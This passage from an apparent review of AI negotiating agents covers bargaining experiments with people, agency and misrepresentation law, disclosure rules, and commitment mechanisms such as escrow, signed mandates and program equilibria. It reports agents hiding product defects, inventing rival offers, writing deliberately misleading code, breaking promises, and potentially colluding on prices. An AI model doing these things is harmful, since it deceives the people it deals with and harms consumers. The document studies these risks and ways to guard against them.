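The effects of warmth between agents are useful evidence about people only if people react similarly. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the competition's agents, and 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations by the first report. People's satisfaction ratings correlated with those from other agents at 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is encouraging, but it concerns how people felt about the negotiation, not what price they accepted. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) later wrote in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that the evidence is "mixed" on whether people respond to an agent's warmth and dominance as they would to a person's.

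Agents can bargain as well as trained people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargain with GPT-5. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, the agent took 60.3% of the surplus on average. However, the agent was always the buyer, and the study's human pairs negotiated a different case, so some of the agent's advantage may come from its role.

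In a second exercise, the agent negotiated a job offer with several terms against students who had just had lessons on this kind of negotiation. Across the class, the students and the agent each played both recruiter and candidate. In 40 balanced negotiations the agent took 46.2%, slightly less than the students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It may be easier for an agent to press for a better price than to beat a prepared person at trading one term for another.

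Simpler games, with fixed rules and no persuasion, show how people treat an agent. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. Each further round cuts the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

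If both players cared only about points, we could work backwards to find the opening offer.

1. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points. After two delays these would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
2. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60, which would be worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
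3. At the start, the first player would need to offer only 16.

People and GPT-5.4 both offered far more than that. GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 chances. The table shows what people offered and how often they accepted an opening offer of less than half. In the third condition, an agent's earnings might go to another participant because of how participants were paid.

| Opponent | People's average opening offer | Low offers that people accepted |
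| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whose earnings might pay a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People were slightly less generous to the agent, but no more likely to reject its low offers. When its earnings might go to a person, they accepted nearly all of its low offers, but offered it no more on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that rejecting an offer makes the harm to another person more obvious. However, participants had to infer that harm from the payment rule, and each condition had only 26 people.

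A larger experiment separates people's attitude to AI from the AI's bargaining skill by using only human players. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play in groups of three, in which any two players could agree on how to split 12 points and leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI", but didn't know how they themselves were labelled.

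In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned 72.5 pence per round, compared with 87.9 pence for those labelled as human, a gap of about 18%. Others left AI-labelled players out of deals slightly more often, but 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

For half the groups, the instructions described the AI players as acting on behalf of a person. The gap was 14.8 pence in these groups, compared with 16.0 pence when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The description may have helped modestly, but there is little evidence that it did. Fu and colleagues similarly found that the chance of benefiting a person didn't lead people to offer an agent more. A principal who uses an agent may therefore start at a disadvantage that the agent has to overcome by bargaining well.

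### Suspicion and honesty

These experiments don't measure whether people catch a particular bluff. The closest evidence comes from *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 290 people talked to agents based on GPT-4o. Some negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. Others dealt with an agent that had a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent that could sell more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable.

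The researchers varied whether people could see some of the agent's written reasoning. Seeing it lowered people's ratings of the agent's truthfulness in both hiring scenarios and with the sales agent. A language model judging the same sales conversations rated the agent as more truthful. The people may have been right to be suspicious, because someone who reads an agent's plan to hide a defect has good reason to distrust it, even if each sentence the agent sends is true.

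In another scenario, where an AI assistant had a reason to hide its professional interests, telling it to be warm also lowered people's ratings of its truthfulness. So a friendly tone that helps against other agents may make people more wary. These findings are tentative because each scenario had 58 participants spread over five versions of the agent, and Cohen and colleagues' method doesn't test for statistical significance.

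People can also bluff against agents. Jahan and Mell (2025), in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, found no significant difference in how much people deceived or how well they did when facing a human or an agent, though they were more emotionally engaged with a human. Telling people that they face an AI seems to make them less generous, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes them less honest. The low honesty scores that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reported for agents come from agents facing each other, and an agent may write differently when negotiating with a person.

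### Who has to honor what an agent says?

Few laws mention language models, but older rules about contracts and false statements cover much of what a negotiating agent does, and they can make its public commitments binding on its principal. Anthropic's claim that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong.

A human salesperson can bind a shop to a deal through *actual authority* or *apparent authority*. The shop gives actual authority by telling the salesperson what to sell and on what terms. Apparent authority exists when the shop's conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the salesperson can make the deal. If the manager privately forbids selling rice below $1.40 but the salesperson agrees to $1.30, the shop usually has to honor the sale because the customer couldn't have known about the limit.

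The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in this legal sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A principal whose language model agent accepts a bad price will therefore usually be bound by it.

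The main exception is a price that the other side knew, or should have known, was a mistake. In 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer didn't honor the deal, and a court probably wouldn't have forced it to.

Deciding what counts as a mistake is harder when a program made the decision. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange let one firm's program sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and expected when writing the program. This approach works for a program with fixed pricing rules, but someone who tells a language model to "get a good price" may have no particular expectation about the messages it will write.

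False information can make a principal liable as well. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the website stated the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, a customer, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It didn't have to decide what the chatbot knew or intended.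 The decision doesn't bind other courts, and customers have more reason to trust an airline's account of its own rules than a seller's claims when haggling.

### When sales talk becomes misrepresentation

Like the professional rules for lawyers described earlier, courts tend to allow negotiators some sales talk and some misstatement of the price they would accept. Inventing a rival offer is riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a tenant alleged that a landlord had falsely claimed to have an offer of $10,000 a year for the premises, and that this led the tenant to sign a lease at that rent. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the tenant could sue for deceit.

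Suppose a rice seller's agent invents a rival offer of $1.80 and the buyer pays $1.80 because of it. If the principal told the agent to make up rival offers, this looks like ordinary fraud. If the principal asked only for the best price, fraud is harder to prove, because it normally requires that somebody knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true. But under general American contract law, a buyer who justifiably relied on an important false statement can often cancel the deal even if the seller made the statement innocently, so the buyer wouldn't have to show that a language model can lie.

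In sales to consumers, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against misleading claims without proving intent. A human buyer who deceives a seller's agent may also be breaking the law. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false statements made to a machine, including implied ones.

### Telling people that they face an AI

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to mislead people into thinking they are dealing with a human in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks.

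Even if a label at the top of the chat identifies an agent as an AI, the agent could undermine that disclosure by telling a human buyer about its new apartment. The buyer also can't learn from the label what limits the agent has or whether the rival offer it cites is real. If the 18% penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found carries over to real sales, principals have a financial reason to hide that they are using an agent.

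## How can agents' commitments be made reliable?

A buyer who knows that a seller is an AI agent still doesn't know how far to rely on a message such as "I can probably do $52, and another buyer mentioned $60." The $52 may not be an offer, the other buyer may not exist, and the rice may never arrive even if the two sides agree. These problems need different remedies. Clearer wording can show whether the $52 is an offer, but it doesn't stop the seller from inventing another buyer, and proof that the other buyer exists doesn't ensure delivery.

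### Putting the terms in a form

The simplest remedy for unclear commitments is to let agents chat freely but treat only formal offers as commitments. Bergemann and colleagues did this by giving agents separate commands for messages and prices. The offer form can also include fields for the delivery date and the condition of the goods, so that the parties have to state terms they might otherwise leave implied.

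| Message | Formal entry |
| --- | --- |
| Seller: "I can probably do $52. Another buyer mentioned $60." | None |
| Buyer: "Is $52 an offer? And do you have a firm offer of $60 that is still open?" | None |
| Seller: "Yes to the $52. I'd have to check on the other buyer." | Offer 7: one 40-kilogram sack, new harvest, dry, $52, delivery by Friday |
| Buyer: "Done." | Accepts offer 7 |

The buyer asks about the rival because the word "mentioned" fails Asher and Lascarides's safety test, and the seller doesn't put any rival offer on record in its answer. Offer 7 also specifies that the rice is dry and when it is due, two points that were never settled in the six-turn haggle over a similar sack. If the rice hasn't arrived by Saturday, the buyer can show that the seller broke its commitment.

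*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests whether restating a deal helps. Two copies of a model cross a board of colored squares, paying a chip of the matching color for each one. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither can finish alone. Before moving, they can negotiate a contract about which squares each will pay for. In one version, a judge model turns their conversation into a list of squares and payments that both players must accept. In another, the conversation itself is the contract, and the judge rereads it at every turn to decide what it covers.

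On boards where each player needed the other, a loose, free-text contract was worse than none. Both players finished in 46% of games with it, 61% with no contract and 79% with the restated contract. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with the free-text one made only half as many further deals. They often said, mistakenly, that the contract already gave them what they needed.

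Precise terms also have a drawback. "Delivery by Friday" doesn't cover what happens if the road floods on Thursday, and Wyse and colleagues expect exact contracts to do less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome.

### Checking messages on the way

In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao proposed a way to enforce such forms. Their framework builds on Agent2Agent, a standard from Google that lets agents from different firms exchange messages and tasks but doesn't evaluate the deals they make. The framework requires each offer to include a turn number, a proposed division and a deadline, and each acceptance to name the offer it accepts. A program between the agents checks their messages. It sends back any that break a rule, flags those that are legal but odd, and logs everything.

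In the main test, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it values more, they earn 400 points together. If they split both goods evenly, they earn 300, or 75% of the best total. Each cell in the table covers 30 negotiations between copies of the same model, with standard deviations in brackets.

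| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: deals | Llama 3.1 8B: share of best total | Llama 4 Scout: deals | Llama 4 Scout: share of best total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | 90% | 75.3% (10.2) | 93.3% | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Formal messages | 100% | 75.8% (15.2) | 100% | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Formal messages and checker | 100% | 78.2% (8.3) | 100% | 82.8% (5.8) |

Albayaydh and Zhao read the three free-text negotiations that Llama 3.1 had supposedly failed, and found that two had ended in agreement. In one of these, the agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms, but the scoring program looked for it on a separate line. In the third negotiation, the agent added "ACCEPT" to its own counterproposal. Formal messages therefore helped the program detect deals more than they helped the agents reach them. This is still useful, because a program that releases payment on acceptance could make the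 same mistakes.

The free-text deals averaged almost exactly what an even split would earn. Formal messages moved Llama 4 Scout about a third of the way from that level to the best total, but the checker barely changed the averages. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that the checker made results more consistent. This is clear for Llama 3.1, but with 30 negotiations, a drop from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be due to chance.

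Two of the proposed rules would also interfere with ordinary haggling. One requires an agent to give a reason if it makes its offer worse for itself twice in a row, as a seller does when it lowers its price from $60 to $58 to $52. Another, read literally, forbids the two sides' latest demands from adding up to more than the total being divided, which would block most opening offers.

A second test used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. Each bidder first sends a *digital fingerprint* of its bid, a short code computed from the number, and reveals the number later. The fingerprint hides the bid until then and prevents the bidder from changing it.

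The bidder that valued the item most won all 30 auctions with each model. When Llama 4 Scout played that bidder, it bid its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A rule that makes honest bidding the best strategy therefore doesn't guarantee honest bids, and knowing who won isn't enough to tell whether the bids were honest. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and did so in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao later found that their code gave the agents the same instructions in every condition, so the task couldn't have tested the framework.

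Both models are small and much less capable than those of late 2026. Better models may need less help with the format, but even then the checker couldn't detect a lie in the accompanying prose. It would pass the false claim "another buyer has offered $60" as long as the format was correct.

### Proving a claim

A seller could back up a claim about a rival by showing an offer that the rival has signed. In the earlier bluffing game, the item is worth $10 to the buyer and 30% of sellers have a real rival offer. When nobody could check sellers' claims, the buyer gained $3.50 on average and sellers with real offers averaged $6.33.

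If the buyer can check the signature on a seller's offer, it will pay the $7 asked by a seller who shows a signed offer and insist on the usual $5 with everyone else. Its average gain rises to 0.3 × $3 + 0.7 × $5 = $4.40, and sellers with real offers always get their $7. Sellers without an offer still get $5, the same as they averaged when they could bluff. However, a friend of the seller could sign a sham offer, knowing that the seller would never enforce it.

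Signatures already support payments by agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on *mandates*, signed records of what a user has authorized. As *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs an open mandate in advance, such as one for a sack of rice at no more than $55. When the agent has found a deal, the merchant signs the final checkout, and closed mandates carry a fingerprint of it. If someone tries to apply the payment to a different checkout, the fingerprints don't match and the check fails. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that an agent can approve a pre-authorized purchase only if the purchase meets the user's conditions precisely. Mandates also expire, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026).

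These records help settle whether an agent had permission to buy, but not whether it bought for good reasons. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. If a seller persuades an agent to pay $55 by inventing a rival buyer, the mandate is still valid.

A signed limit is also a weak bargaining commitment. An hour later, the principal can sign a new mandate for $58, and a seller who sees the $55 limit has good reason to ask for $55.

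AP2's mandates and receipts leave a trail of evidence. A fuller log could include the agent's instructions, so that an arbitrator could compare them with what the agent wrote, as experimenters do. The log would contain the principal's reservation price, which the principal won't want to publish. The principal could instead publish only a hash of the instructions before the talks and show the instructions to an arbitrator if there is a dispute. This would expose a lie about the agent's limit, though only after the deal.

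### Making a broken promise expensive

Without a contract, players in Wyse and colleagues' game could still promise to pay for each other's moves. They failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Under the restated contract, the program made the agreed payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay lost all its points.

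A *deposit* works like that penalty. Suppose a seller has promised a sack for $52 and someone else then offers $60, so breaking the promise would gain the seller $8. If the first buyer could prove the breach only half the time, the deposit would have to be more than $16 to deter it. A small seller may not have that much to spare on every order.

With *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's $52 until the rice arrives. Somebody then has to decide whether the rice arrived and was dry. Software can sometimes make that decision for digital services. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) cites one proposal that ties payment to running a service and another that makes payments refundable when delivery comes later.

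Two deposits can replace the third party. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari applied this idea to digital goods in a 2019 paper cited by *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023). In a simple version for the sack of rice, the buyer locks up the $52 plus a $20 deposit, the seller locks up $20, and a program releases the money only when both confirm delivery. A seller who sends nothing loses its $20. A buyer who has received the rice gets $20 back by confirming and nothing by refusing. But the buyer could also demand $10 from the seller in exchange for confirming. Without confirmation, the seller would lose $72 and the buyer only $20, so the seller might pay.

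*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile, using six model set-ups and four games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. One way is a contract, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each one does. For example, two players might get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If they agree that a defector pays the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 points from cooperating.

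In the table, 0% means that everybody defects and 100% means that everybody cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned most.

| Arrangement | All models | After users switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One game, no help | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with their recent records and their partners' | 23% | Not tested |
| New partners, with their recent records | 32% | Not tested |
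| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the single game can sustain full cooperation, so the poor results for reputation come from how the models used the records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. More information also made the results slightly worse, which fits the claim in *The Memory Curse* (2026) that longer histories erode cooperation between language model agents. Reputation may work better with a simple summary than with a full history, but Tewolde and colleagues didn't test one.

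Contracts did best partly because the experimenters enforced them perfectly. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that real contracts leave things out and are costly to enforce. Deposits and ratings should also be tied to the principal, since an agent can come back under a new name.

### Programs that read each other

Escrow works because both sides trust one program that neither controls. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that two separate programs can achieve something similar if each can read the other's code. Suppose a sack of rice is worth $60 to the buyer and $44 to the seller. They have agreed on a price of $52 and must send the money and the rice at the same time. Each cell gives the buyer's gain, then the seller's.

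| | Seller ships | Seller keeps the sack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer pays | $8, $8 | −$52, $52 |
| Buyer keeps the money | $60, −$44 | $0, $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides would normally cheat. Suppose both instead hand over the decision to programs with this text: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, honor the deal. Otherwise, don't." The texts match, so both sides honor the deal and gain $8. If the buyer submits any other program, the texts differ, the seller's program keeps the sack, and the buyer gains nothing at best. The same goes for the seller, so this is an equilibrium, even if the two sides never meet again.

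Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Here that means any price from $44 to $60, so the method can secure a deal but doesn't determine which deal is fair.

A program that cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own is fragile. If one is written in C++ and the other in Python, they cheat each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes. A more robust program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Logicians have shown that two such programs will find the proof if they can search far enough, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

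*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes another program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other player's program and copies its choice. When two copies of this program meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and then all the earlier ones copy it. If the probability is 5%, a buyer who always cheats gets a free sack 5% of the time, which earns $3 on average, compared with $8 from dealing honestly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that this design runs into endless loops with more than two players.

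Language models don't fit the scheme directly. Companies usually keep a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behavior) private, and principals have good reason to hide instructions that contain their reservation price. Even if two agents showed each other identical instructions, neither could be sure which model the other was using. The same model can also give different answers to the same input, so reading its weights and instructions would still not show what it will do next.

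One way to make commitments reliable is to have models write short programs that act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would always cooperate with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time, though models did worse on programs that make random choices. In another test, agents whose instructions encouraged deception wrote some code mainly to mislead the reader, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

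*Conditional Recall* raises the further difficulty that a player may change its code after the other side has inspected it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players publish their strategies in plain English instead of code, and one of them then decides whether to split a sum or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and made the decision for that player. Of nine strategies, the best was to share only with those who would share back, and the worst was always to take everything. But Claude applied each strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another, whereas a real negotiating agent could.

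For now, it seems more practical to keep the model private and disclose only a small program around it, such as the one that releases payments. The other side can then read that program and doesn't have to trust the model's words.

### The case against stronger commitment

Commitments can help people keep honest deals, but they can also back up threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it also enables extortion and brinkmanship, and can leave agents unable to back out when something goes wrong. For example, software that blocks any payment above $1.20 makes a buyer's threat to walk away credible.

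Such locks also reward whoever uses them first. Take the bag of rice with $1.00 of surplus, which two flexible agents would split evenly. If only one side locks its price, it gets 80 cents and the other gets 20. If both lock at the same moment, there is no deal. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side locks with a probability p at which locking and staying flexible pay the same:

80(1 − p) = 20p + 50(1 − p), so p = 0.6.

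The two locks then clash 36% of the time, and each side averages 32 cents instead of 50, so both would be better off if neither could lock.

Research on *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that run exactly as written, raises similar concerns. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) shows that giving one player such a contract amounts to letting that player move first while the others respond. In an example from *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), several vendors compete for one buyer. One vendor deploys a contract that reacts to the others' commitments, and in the resulting equilibrium that vendor takes the entire gain, leaving nothing for the buyer or the other vendors. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) studies the same danger in auctions.

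Commitments can also stabilize cartels. In the earlier example of two rice shops, undercutting earned $99 in a day and keeping to the cartel price earned $50. If each shop posted a $60 deposit that it would lose by cutting its price, undercutting would earn only $39, so the cartel would hold even if the shops competed for just one day.

### What agents should be free to commit to

One safeguard is to allow only commitments that everyone they bind has accepted. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes these multilateral commitments from unilateral ones. Tewolde and colleagues required acceptance, partly because earlier theory shows that payments promised by one side alone don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Requiring acceptance would permit escrow and forbid the $1.20 lock. It wouldn't stop the two shops' deposit scheme, because both shops accept it and their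 customers have no say.

A market's operator could refuse to run contracts between competitors that depend on their prices. It could also control what agents learn about one another. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much programs knew about their opponents in simulated prisoner's dilemmas, and found that more information led to more cooperation. They treat cooperation in these games as a model of collusion, and suggest limiting what agents can know about each other. But a buyer and a seller need some of the same openness to trust each other, so an operator would have to let trading partners inspect the payment programs while preventing rival sellers from seeing each other's plans.

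A more ambitious idea is the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents negotiate that leaves no principal worse off. Suppose an arbitrator can resolve a clash between two locks by setting the price at $1.50 and charging each side 30 cents, which leaves each with 20 cents. If the agents take the arbitrator into account, locking is never worse than staying flexible, so both always lock and get 20 cents each. But if they decide whether to lock as though a clash still paid nothing, they lock 60% of the time, as before, and each side's average payoff rises from 32 cents to about 39.

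Each principal therefore has to trust that the other's agent ignores the arbitrator when it decides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues the work on when safe Pareto improvements apply.

### Who should run the market?

Many of these remedies give power to whoever operates the market, and an operator has interests of its own. If it earns a fee on every sale, it may tolerate false claims that help close deals. An operator that keeps every log also knows every principal's limit and could use that knowledge to favor its own agents. *Conditional Recall* cites research showing that auctioneers who can exploit private information undermine many standard auction designs.

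In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He argues for dividing power among different institutions. In the rice market, one body might write the offer forms, another might hold deposits, and an independent tribunal might open the logs and order refunds. Albayaydh and Zhao also want their message rules to develop as an open extension to Agent2Agent, so that no firm gains an advantage by owning them. Separate bodies would cost more and act more slowly than a single platform, and the extra cost and delay may be hard to justify for a $2 bag of rice.

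Baronchelli also asks whether people harmed by many agents at once can reach someone with the authority to fix the problem. If every seller's agent settled on the same high price, a tribunal that hears complaints about single deals couldn't help a customer who overpaid, because the customer would have no broken promise or false statement to point to. A competition authority could help if it had access to the logs of several markets and could order tests, such as briefly hiding rivals' prices from the agents to see whether their own prices fall.
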